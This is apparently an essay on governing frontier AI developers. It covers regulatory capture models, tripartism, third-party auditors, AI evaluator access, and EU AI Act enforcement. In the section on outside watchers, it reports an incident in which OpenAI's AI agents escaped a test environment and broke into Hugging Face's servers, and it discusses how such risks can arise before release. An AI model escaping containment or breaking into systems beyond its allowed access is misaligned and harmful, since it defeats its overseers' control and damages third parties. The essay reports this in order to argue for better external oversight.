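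The plan also depends on governments carrying out its later stages. Developers used to flexible principles may lobby against detailed rules, and a legislature may never fund more experts. Lawmakers could guard against this by setting a date after which strict default rules would apply to any developer without an approved framework. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest such defaults on page 108 because powerful companies would then bear the burden of justifying something different.

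### Private governance

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed in 2025 that private organizations, authorized and overseen by the government, should set standards for frontier developers and certify those that met them. Participation would be voluntary, but developers that took part would gain protection from some lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

Supporters can argue that private certifiers would pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and could revise their standards faster than a government agency. Several certifiers could also try different methods, so one certifier's mistake would not be written into law. The legal protection would give developers a reason to join without an explicit threat, which fits what Short and Toffel found about when companies keep their commitments.

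But that protection would remove one of the outside pressures on developers. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies joined Responsible Care partly as insurance against blame. Ball's scheme could attract reckless developers for the same reason, unless certifiers turned them away.

Certifiers might be unwilling to be strict if developers paid them and could take their business elsewhere, because a strict certifier would lose customers to a lenient one. The government could withdraw its authorization from a lenient certifier, but it would need its own experts to find out that the certifier was approving bad work. Officials could instead assign a certifier to each developer, so that no company could shop for the easiest one. Certifiers would then have less reason to relax their standards, but also less competitive pressure to improve their methods.

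## What capture is and why cooperation invites it

A private certifier who depends on a developer's fees has an obvious reason to be lenient. Public officials don't depend on those fees, but Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that help a regulator and a firm trust each other also help the firm win the regulator over (pp. 54–56). Anyone who defends cooperation with AI developers therefore has to explain how it differs from capture and how an outsider could tell the difference.

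### Two explanations for the same facts

The study of 96 Australian agencies that inspired the idea of the benign big gun shows the problem well. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms, and less likely to prosecute them, when:

- they regulated few companies
- those companies all belonged to one industry
- the same inspectors regularly dealt with the same companies
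- many of the inspectors had worked in the industry.

Scholz's game predicts this pattern, since an agency that regulates a few firms in one industry meets each of them often. Inspectors who came from the industry also belong to the same professional networks as the people they inspect.

Capture explains the pattern equally well. Inspectors may grow fond of managers they see every month, and former managers who become inspectors may still think like managers. The study didn't measure results, so it can't show which explanation is right.

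Repeated contact also makes bribery easier, because the two sides can slowly test whether they can trust each other to keep a corrupt bargain. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that people who look for police corruption look at the squads that deal with gambling and prostitution, not burglary. They also report, from data they call highly speculative, that corruption was more likely in Australian agencies that had close relations with an industry and also punished it regularly. An official who never punishes anyone has little to offer in return for a bribe. The finding is awkward for responsive regulation, which recommends combining cooperation with punishment.

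Governments' standard remedies for capture include rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion and making one agency cover several industries. According to *Tripartism*, all of these inhibit cooperation. A firm has less reason to build a good record with an inspector it will not see again, and an inspector without discretion cannot accept a cleaner production process in place of the scrubber the law requires.

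A regulator of frontier AI would oversee few companies, all in one industry, and would probably need to recruit some of its experts from them. This would make both cooperation with developers and capture by them unusually easy.

### The capture model

Ayres and Braithwaite add capture to Scholz's game on pages 63 to 68. They express both sides' payoffs in money and make them symmetrical:

| | Agency is lenient | Agency enforces strictly |
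|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm R; agency R | Firm S; agency T |
| **Firm evades** | Firm T; agency S | Firm P; agency P |

As in the original game, T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. The agency's payoff represents the interests of everyone except the firm. Lobbying, friendship or bribes can make officials also care about the firm, and α measures how much. A captured agency's payoff is α times the firm's payoff plus (1 − α) times the agency's original payoff. Officials ignore the firm's interests when α is 0 and consider only those interests when α is 1.

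Where the two sides' payoffs are equal, capture makes no difference. But letting a firm cheat, which used to be worth S to the agency, is now worth αT + (1 − α)S, which is more. Being strict with a firm that complies used to be worth T, and is now worth αS + (1 − α)T, which is less. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three forms of capture by how these changes alter the outcome:

- Inefficient capture: the firm and the agency were cooperating, but the firm begins to cheat and the agency stays lenient.
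- Zero-sum capture: the firm was evading and the agency was enforcing strictly, but the agency becomes lenient while the firm goes on evading.
- Efficient capture: the firm was evading and the agency was enforcing strictly, but both begin to cooperate.

Some capture can be good for society, because an agency that ignores the firm's interests will impose large costs on a compliant firm for a small public gain. The firm's owners and workers are part of society too, so some sympathy for them can improve the result.

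An agency stops punishing cheating when leniency is worth more to it than conflict, that is, when αT + (1 − α)S > P, or equivalently when α > (P − S)/(T − S). The threshold is the same for zero-sum and inefficient capture because both depend on the agency tolerating cheating.

An agency no longer prefers to defect against a compliant firm when αS + (1 − α)T is less than R, or equivalently when α is above (T − R)/(T − S), the threshold for efficient capture. This threshold is always below one half because the game assumes that 2R is greater than T + S.

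Either threshold can be the lower one:

| Payoffs | Agency tolerates cheating if α is above | Agency stops turning on compliant firms if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The same amount of sympathy can ruin enforcement in one industry and improve it in another. Suppose α is 0.3, so that letting a firm cheat is worth 1.5 to the agency and being strict with a compliant firm is worth 3.5. With the payoffs in the top row, punishing the cheat is worth only 1 and cooperating with the compliant firm only 3, so the agency tolerates cheating and is still tempted to be harsh with firms that comply. With the payoffs in the bottom row, punishing the cheat is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 4, so the agency does both.

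The order depends on whether strict enforcement does more good against cheats or against compliant firms. In the bottom row, strictness gains the agency 2 against a cheat but only 1 against a compliant firm, so as its sympathy grows, the agency stops wanting to be harsh with compliant firms before it stops wanting to punish cheats. In the top row, the figures are reversed, so the order is too. In Scholz's pollution example, strict enforcement has the same cost and benefit whether or not the firm has complied, so the two thresholds are equal and no amount of sympathy produces efficient capture alone.

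Where harmful capture comes first, it mainly threatens cooperation that already works. With the payoffs in the top row, inefficient capture reduces the combined payoff of the firm and everyone else from 6 to 5. Zero-sum capture, despite its name, raises it from 2 to 5, because the earlier conflict was so wasteful. Ayres and Braithwaite think that in many real cases zero-sum capture would lower the total, and they call it inequitable regardless, because it gives cheats an advantage over firms that obey the law. Their formulas imply that whenever zero-sum capture lowers the total, efficient capture has the lower threshold.

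Even then, capture may go beyond the efficient form. In the model, firms buy sympathy through lobbying. With the payoffs in the bottom row, raising α to 0.2 increases the firm's payoff from 2 to 4, and raising it to 0.4 increases the payoff to 5. A firm will pay for the increase from 0.2 to 0.4 if it costs less than 1. Once the agency has passed both thresholds, the firm always does better by cheating.

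Nobody has measured α in a real agency, and a single number can't describe an agency in which some officials are tougher than others. The model also assumes that lobbying changes both of the agency's attitudes together. Ayres and Braithwaite suspect that it is easier to persuade officials to be fair to a cooperative firm than to persuade them to ignore cheating. They hope that training and the disapproval of colleagues can widen this gap, so that officials think it equally wrong to harass a compliant firm and to let a cheat go. They say on page 70 that failure to punish cheating firms is probably the main problem in regulation.

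### Other accounts of capture

Ayres and Braithwaite are concerned with officials who enforce existing rules, but an industry can also capture regulation when lawmakers write the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate the article with that idea.

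According to Stigler, industries seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures that affect related products, and help fixing prices. A subsidy is often less attractive than a barrier because new firms will enter the industry to share the money.

Stigler's main example was the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, roads were better, and railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited truckloads to 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

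This is a warning for those who want governments to approve frontier models before release. The leading developers might find such a rule burdensome but still gain from it if it kept out new competitors. Officials could then serve the industry even while enforcing the rule faithfully against everyone.

However, an industry's gain from a rule does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticize Stigler for inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so researchers who look for winners will find them. An industry might benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of a rule that serves the public.

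Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, a researcher should:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

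Few accusations of capture meet this standard. For example, writers often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things as the railroads did. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows only what Olney predicted. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are currently much more common.

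Efficient capture would not count as capture under this definition, because the public gains from it. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, whereas Stigler described firms using regulation to create barriers to entry. Critics of AI governance work mostly fear corrosive capture. Yew and Judge's quotations from developers are evidence of what the developers intended and did, but not that policy changed as a result.

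Officials may also come to favor an industry without anyone offering them anything. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), the legal scholar James Kwak describes how firms can gain influence through social relationships and status. According to ProMarket's summary of the idea, regulators are more likely to adopt positions held by people they see as members of their own group. Kwak argues that the financial industry seems to have convinced federal agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 that deregulation was in the public interest.

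Kwak concedes that cultural capture is hard to identify because regulatory decisions have many causes. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak adds that the hard part is distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. An AI official who shares developers' optimism about the technology may have picked it up from them or reached it independently. Carpenter and Moss would call the official's optimism capture only if firms had deliberately shaped the official's views and the public had suffered.

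Informational capture comes from officials depending on an industry for what they know. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) cites research by Sidney Shapiro and Rena Steinzor, who found that industry influenced US rules most where the technology was complex and the public paid little attention. Frontier AI is complex, but it now attracts a lot of public attention.

Neither cultural nor informational capture has to change α. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, captured officials know that the firm is cheating and care less about it. But officials who care only about the public will also let a developer off if they come to believe that the safety test it skipped was unnecessary. Rules against gifts and bribes would not prevent this, but independent experts might.

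### The revolving door

Many people suspect officials who used to work for the industry they regulate, or hope to work for it later. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) tested this suspicion on inspectors of Australian nursing homes and found three distinct attitudes that people might call capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems homes faced in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness about enforcement.

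Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Those who hoped for a job in the industry were more likely to identify and sympathize with it. But neither their attitudes nor their careers explained much about how strictly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mostly on the situation officials are in, not on a lasting trait they bring from a previous job. They therefore thought it was a mistake to restrict movement between the agency and the industry.

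They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency can therefore become more lenient without any of its inspectors changing their minds, and a survey of those who remain would not show why.

Zheng (2015), in *The revolving door*, reports that a growing number of studies either find no conclusive evidence of capture or find that the revolving door leads to more aggressive regulation. But De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why capture through the revolving door could be hard to detect. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official who has seen lenient colleagues get good jobs knows to be lenient without being told. De Chiara and Schwarz think that closing the revolving door would solve this problem but create other inefficiencies.

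The nursing home study is good evidence against assuming that former industry staff will enforce the rules weakly. It is weaker evidence about a senior official who decides whether one company may release one valuable model. Such an official would have much more discretion than a nursing home inspector, and a developer would have much more to gain from a favorable decision.

### Telling capture from cooperation

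Reiss argues that capture and collaboration differ only in degree, or in how people judge the results afterward. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX is an example of capture, and its safety reporting programs are an example of collaboration. Since 1975, the agency has promised not to punish airlines and their staff for safety problems they report. The programs have produced about 900,000 reports, with information the agency could not have obtained otherwise, though a cynic could call them capture too. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same period, although Reiss does not claim that the programs caused this.

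The FAA also had a close relationship with Southwest Airlines. According to Reiss, an FAA inspector warned of cracks in the airline's planes as early as 2003, but nothing happened because a more senior inspector was on good terms with the airline's managers. FAA staff let Southwest fly planes with problems and told it about inspections in advance.

In the capture model, a cooperative agency and a captured one behave alike as long as the firm complies. When the firm cheats and the agency knows about it, only the cooperative agency punishes the firm. The most informative way to tell them apart is therefore to look at what a regulator does about violations it has discovered, which an observer can do without waiting for a crash.

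A single unpunished violation proves little in this test, because responsive regulators ignore some technical breaches and try persuasion first. An observer should follow a case over time to see whether the agency got tougher when the firm failed to fix the problem, and whether any leniency followed a rule that applied to everyone. Southwest's treatment depended on whom its managers knew, whereas leniency under the FAA's reporting programs did follow such a rule. The programs excluded most crimes and any problem that an airline disclosed because it expected an inspection.

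A regulator can also avoid the test by not looking for violations. Several other signs are therefore useful:

| | Suggests cooperation | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Officials check what firms tell them, sometimes without notice | Officials take firms' word or warn them of visits |
| Flexibility | Firms do more than the rules require in return | Firms get exemptions and do nothing extra |
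| Differences between firms | Firms with better records get gentler treatment | Firms with better connections get gentler treatment |
| Tough officials | They stay, and their superiors act on their warnings | Their superiors ignore them, or they leave |

None of these tests proves capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because an agency may fail to punish firms for other reasons. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, many people said the industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. Some of its staff had accepted gifts and let companies change their bids after winning. But Reiss cites a study in which Christopher Carrigan traced many of the agency's problems to its conflicting duties.

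The cause of an agency's failure matters to anyone trying to repair it, since more money will not make officials less friendly with the industry, and replacing them will not resolve conflicting duties. The cause matters much less to a firm deciding whether to cheat. If the firm expects no punishment, tit-for-tat has already failed, whether the officials are captured, confused or short of staff.

The same is true if the agency has no power to punish. A government office that tests models only with developers' permission may be loyal to the public, but nobody can confirm this by watching whether it imposes penalties. Even when a regulator can impose penalties, outsiders can apply the test only if they learn about the violations, which the regulator and the firm may both prefer to keep quiet.

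## Outside groups as a check on regulator and firm

Outside groups can check a captured regulator only if they have the information it has and the power to act on it. Ayres and Braithwaite propose to give them both through tripartism, which makes a public interest group a third player alongside the agency and the firm.

### Three rights

On pages 57 and 58, Ayres and Braithwaite define tripartism by three rights that the law gives the group:

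- Information: the group and all its members can see whatever the regulator can see.
- A seat: the group takes part when the agency and the firm negotiate.
- Standing: the group can sue or prosecute under the same statute as the regulator.

Their simplest example is workplace safety (p. 59). Workers elect a safety representative, who goes around with the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and gets a copy of the report. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representative can bring the enforcement action instead. Most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along roughly these lines.

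The group can act out of self-interest. On page 58, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend the public's interest in well-made cars, and that flour millers might be the best people to challenge a deal that keeps wheat expensive. By the same reasoning, a company whose servers AI agents had broken into might be a good third party in AI regulation.

An outside group's legal standing makes its other rights more valuable. A firm listens to the group during negotiations because the group could go to court. Standing also helps officials punish a firm without ruining their relationship with it, since they can explain that the group will act if they don't (p. 86).

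Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for enforcing existing rules, and they warn that one outside group would not be enough for writing new ones. This limits its use in AI, where much of the argument is still about what the rules should be. *Tripartism* also described the case for the idea as "purely theoretical".

### The price of capture

In the capture model, a firm spends L on lobbying to make officials care enough about its interests to tolerate cheating. If N outside groups can each enforce the law too, winning over the agency is no longer enough, because any one of the groups can still take the firm to court. The firm then has to spend (N + 1)L, assuming each group costs as much to win over as the agency (pp. 71–73).

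For example, suppose freedom to cheat is worth $9 million to a firm, and the regulator and each outside group cost $2 million apiece to capture. With no outside groups, the firm spends $2 million and nets $7 million. With three groups, it spends $8 million and still nets $1 million. With four, it would have to spend $10 million, so a rational firm will not attempt it.

This result depends on each group being able to act alone. If the agency and the four groups could act only by majority vote, the firm would need to capture only three of the five, for $6 million. The model also assumes that the groups want what an honest agency would want, and that the firm must pay for each one separately. The last assumption is doubtful in AI. If several nonprofits depend on the same donors, a company on good terms with those donors may influence all the nonprofits for little more than the cost of influencing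 one.

In reality, some groups would cost more to capture than others, which Ayres and Braithwaite think is an advantage. They suggest that a company would be foolish to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. If each of four groups has a 1 in 5 chance of having a leader who would refuse a bribe, there is a 59% chance that at least one does, in which case the firm will have wasted whatever it spent on the others.

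However, the simplest version of tripartism includes only one outside group. In the example, adding that group raises the cost of capture to $4 million, but cheating still pays. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore also rely on "contestable guardianship."

A group that oversees the regulator also needs oversight, and adding another group to provide it only repeats the problem. Ayres and Braithwaite want the existing overseers to worry about being replaced. They borrow the idea from economics, where a company with no competitors may still keep its prices low for fear of attracting one. Similarly, the leaders of a group that goes easy on a firm could lose an election within the group, or the group could lose its seat to a rival. Most members will never read the reports, but a few readers are enough to alert the others (pp. 83–84).

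*Tripartism* gives an example from the early 1980s, when one of its authors was at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes turned down a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation might still step in. The body in charge of the committees told the federation when consumers had something at stake, because it expected political trouble if the federation found out later.

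The threat of replacement puts pressure on an outside group only if rivals could do its job. Few organizations can properly test the most capable AI models, so an incumbent evaluator is under less pressure than a consumer representative on a standards committee.

### Zealous groups and weak ones

Companies may worry more about a group that refuses to compromise than about one that is too friendly. Ayres and Braithwaite call such refusal their major concern about tripartism. A union leader can win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a quiet settlement, and an environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory (p. 75). Scholz's study of OSHA, in which labor involvement was associated with less effective enforcement, gives this fear some support. Letting each group act alone makes the problem worse. If each of four groups has a 1 in 10 chance of being zealous, there is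 a 34% chance that at least one will be, and one is enough to upset cooperation that suits everybody else.

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups become adversarial largely because others shut them out (pp. 75–77). A group that rarely gets a chance to intervene has strong reason to demand as much as possible, because officials may undo a compromise once the group is no longer involved. If its leaders cannot win real improvements, they offer their members symbolic victories instead. By contrast, powerful union federations in Australia and Sweden rarely gave up real gains for symbolic ones.

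A group without information will also make mistakes, sometimes attacking a firm that is complying and sometimes leaving alone a firm that is cheating. Both errors weaken a firm's reason to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite give no figures for this, but Scholz's pollution example can supply some. When nobody makes mistakes, steady compliance costs the firm $2 million a year and steady evasion costs $3 million. If the group misjudges the firm one time in five, compliance costs an average of $2.4 million and evasion $2.6 million. If it misjudges the firm one time in four, both cost $2.5 million, so the firm gains nothing by complying.

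This is a good argument for sharing information with groups that would use it to tell good firms from bad ones. It is less persuasive about people who object to the whole industry. Someone who believes that frontier AI could kill everyone may want development to stop no matter how many documents they read or meetings they attend. Ayres and Braithwaite do have another safeguard, since a zealous group must convince a judge against evidence from both the agency and the firm (p. 77).

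Weak groups may be more common than zealous ones. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Joseph Rees's study of an OSHA program in which committees of workers and managers took over much of the safety inspection (pp. 88–89). The committees usually agreed quickly on what to fix, whether or not a rule required it. This mattered because the program's designers estimated that enforcing the rules could prevent only 40% to 60% of injuries that caused lost working time. But when the two sides disagreed, managers sometimes announced what would happen, and the workers gave way.

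Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism will fail where the weaker side has neither power nor information (p. 59). They want the state to pay for technical advisers. They also point out that some useful knowledge requires no training. For example, nursing home residents know better than an inspector who comes once a year whether their dinner arrives cold (p. 87). The users of an AI model may notice everyday faults before anyone else, but they are unlikely to discover whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator needs specialists to find that out.

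### Auditors in Gujarat

Specialists often work as auditors, and an auditor hired by the firm is in a much weaker position than a group with enforcement rights. The auditor can report a violation but cannot prosecute it, and it depends on the firm for future business, as a private certifier does.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much damage this does and whether a government can repair it. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire private auditors, who took measurements on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about $480 for an audit that would typically cost around $800 to do properly. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

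The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor about $900, so the plant paid nothing.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
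- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, the fine matter in boiler smoke, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but 59% were over it when measured again. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

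Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. They think the changes reinforced one another. For instance, an auditor on a generous fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements.

The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the study. The same reforms might achieve less in AI if no regulator could act on what the auditors found. Smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, although a second team could repeat many of an evaluator's tests if the developer gave it the same access.

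### AI's outside watchers

Several kinds of outsiders and insiders now watch frontier developers, but none has all three of the rights that define tripartism.

| | Information | Seat in negotiations | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Extensive, while the developer allows it | No | No |
| **Government testing institutes** | What developers agree to share | They can advise officials | No |
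| **Whistleblowers** | What they see at work | No | No |
| **Nonprofits that sue** | Mostly what is public | No | Only under general laws |

Until recently, evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which is itself an evaluator, says that testing the final model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

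Developers have since given evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic can make METR remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

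OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, under rules that limit its access. The team is allowed to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a separate promise, made under a White House accord.

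These evaluators may well learn more about the models than any government office does, but they have access only because the developers agreed to it. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine, which removes one conflict of interest. Another remains because evaluators depend on access that the developer can decline to renew. Apollo Research's right to describe the limits on its work helps, because OpenAI would at least face embarrassment if it restricted the team too much.

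Drawing on the Gujarat reforms, a government could also assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from an industry levy, and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

Government institutes are part of the state, so an outside group would need to watch them too. When the UK's institute keeps its test results private, nobody outside can judge whether the government responded to them properly. Under tripartism, a public interest group would also see those results.

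### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examine its internal records. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

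OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company claimed all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

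The researchers gave a different account. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but receiving no details and nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak's reply, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni reported being told in the exit call that the company objected to so much contact with outside safety organizations. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

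Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Wang had received the access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes, they wrote. The three also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR.

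OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that gives evaluators access to its secrets needs rules about who may share what. But if employees do not know where the limits are, they will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state those limits clearly, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. The November agreements show that OpenAI kept working with METR, although Mowshowitz's criticism suggests that the researchers had some reason to worry about narrower access.

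Whistleblower laws may be little help in a case like this. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs, not exposing wrongdoing, and an evaluator relies on many such ordinary conversations.

### Going to court

Nonprofits that sue can act where evaluators cannot, but they know much less. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

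The nonprofits can argue that no business should be allowed to impose a danger that its own leaders describe in such terms, and that somebody has to act if regulators won't. The companies can answer that warning about a risk is not an unfair business practice, that elected lawmakers should decide whether to halt an industry, and that an order against five American developers would not stop their foreign rivals. They can also question whether the nonprofits have suffered a loss that would entitle them to sue.

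The lawsuit differs from the enforcement Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Under tripartism, a group enforces the same specific statute as the regulator, so it might ask a court to penalize a developer for skipping a required safety test. The False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue people who defraud the US government, is a closer precedent. *Tripartism* reports that after Congress strengthened the act, citizens brought a surge of cases, mostly against defense contractors.

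The nonprofits demand a halt, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect of groups with little information and no part in negotiations. But they might demand one even if they had both, if they believe the danger is great enough. One way to find out would be to give such groups access to developers' safety records and a part in negotiations, and see whether any of them began to ask for less than a halt.

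Evaluators' published findings could give these groups some of the evidence they lack. But if those findings started appearing in lawsuits, developers would have a reason to show evaluators less, which they can do as long as access is voluntary.

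## What sanctions stand behind cooperation with AI developers

Voluntary access lasts only as long as a developer wants it to, so the defense of collaboration depends on what governments can do when a developer stops cooperating. In December 2026, the European Commission could demand documents, test models and impose fines of billions of euros. Three American states had passed laws with fines of at most $3 million per violation, but only California's was in force. The US federal government and the UK relied mostly on developers' promises.

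| | Information | Inspection | Largest fine | Power to stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Anything needed to assess compliance | Officials can test models and ask for source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission |
| **California** | Reports listed in the law | None specific to AI | $1 million per violation | None | Attorney General, through the courts |
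| **New York** (from January 2027) | Reports listed in the law | None stated | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None | Attorney General, through the courts |
| **Illinois** (partly from January 2027, fully from January 2028) | Reports listed in the law | A private auditor hired by the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None | Attorney General, through the courts |
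| **US federal government** | What developers agree to share | Tests by agreement | None for breaking safety promises | None for safety, though agencies can stop buying from a company | White House and federal agencies |
| **United Kingdom** | What developers agree to share | Tests by agreement | None for breaking safety promises | None under the voluntary arrangements | Mostly the developers |

### The European Union

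The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. As Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, these duties have applied since August 2025, but until August 2, 2026 the Commission's AI Office could engage with companies only informally. The European Commission publishes the current text of the Act, and the main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. Apart from fines, they form a sequence much like an enforcement pyramid:

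1. Dialogue. The AI Office discusses a model's tests and safeguards with the developer.
2. Request for information. The Commission demands documents by a deadline.
3. Evaluation. The AI Office tests the model or appoints independent experts to do so.
4. Request for measures. The Commission asks the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk.
5. Restriction, withdrawal or recall. The Commission asks the developer to limit a model's availability or take it off the market.

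The dialogue is optional, so the Commission can go straight to an evaluation if it suspects a systemic risk. This partly meets Baldwin and Black's objection that a potentially catastrophic risk may require starting at the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid. A developer can also use the dialogue to offer safeguards, and Article 93 lets the Commission make that offer binding and close the case. This comes close to enforced self-regulation, because the developer proposes the rule and the Commission makes it compulsory.

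Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but the text as of July 2026 has no such tier. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

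The power to remove a model is weaker than it sounds, because Article 93 describes it as a request and the penalty in Article 101 for ignoring the request is a fine. A developer that expected a model to earn much more than 3% of its turnover might decide to pay, although the regulator would then have strong reason to investigate it again.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. When Christoph wrote in May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. During its first year, the AI Office worked with developers and others to produce the code and guidelines on the Act. Under those guidelines, signatories will receive "increased trust" and other companies can expect more requests for information.

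Scholz's model supports watching uncooperative firms more closely. However, signing a code takes little effort, so a regulator that follows the theory would base its trust on what a company does after signing. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether signing should lower the fine or a broken promise should raise it.

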